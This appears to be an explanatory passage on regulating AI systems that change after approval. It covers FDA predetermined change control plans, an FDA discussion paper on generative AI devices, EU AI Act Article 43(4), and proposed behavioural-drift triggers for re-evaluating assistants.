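In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with its application for approval. The plan covers the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The maker can then introduce the planned changes without a new application for each, though some modifications still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Akin Gump, 2024) traces the idea to a 2019 white paper. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, a final version from August 2025.

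The maker of a sepsis model could plan to retrain it every year on recent patients and release the new version only if it passed a specified test. Such a plan suits scheduled retraining because the developer knows when the model will change and can test the new version first. The developer of an assistant that learns from each user can describe the learning mechanism and its limits in advance, but not what each copy will learn.

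In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper is neither draft guidance nor policy, and gives 19 October 2026 as the deadline for comments. The discussion paper raises the possibility that makers will have to monitor both the device and its underlying general-purpose model. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is looking at risk over whole conversations, and is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Both ideas are close to trajectory-centred evaluation.

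Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. If the provider determined a change in advance and described it in the documentation for the system's first conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements), the change doesn't count as a "substantial modification" and so doesn't require a new assessment. The rule has little practical effect so far because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

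Abraham and Bucknall find that, for unplanned changes, European rules on general-purpose models use terms such as "material" or "substantial" change without clear thresholds. The European Commission's guidelines give an indicative threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning. An assistant that learns only by writing notes would presumably never reach it, however much its behaviour changed.

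They propose three triggers instead. A large change in capabilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation, measurable drift in behaviour on a large set of prompts would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a system prompt or filter would require disclosure. Barez similarly suggests limiting how far a system may drift from its evaluated state before a new evaluation is due. Developers could learn to do well on a known set of prompts, so Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or keeping some secret.

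A single limit on total drift would also penalise adaptation. When a shop changes its terms, an assistant that adopts the new terms changes more of its answers than one that ignores them. A regulator could avoid this by applying the limit only to answers that should stay the same and judging the others on whether they are correct under current conditions.
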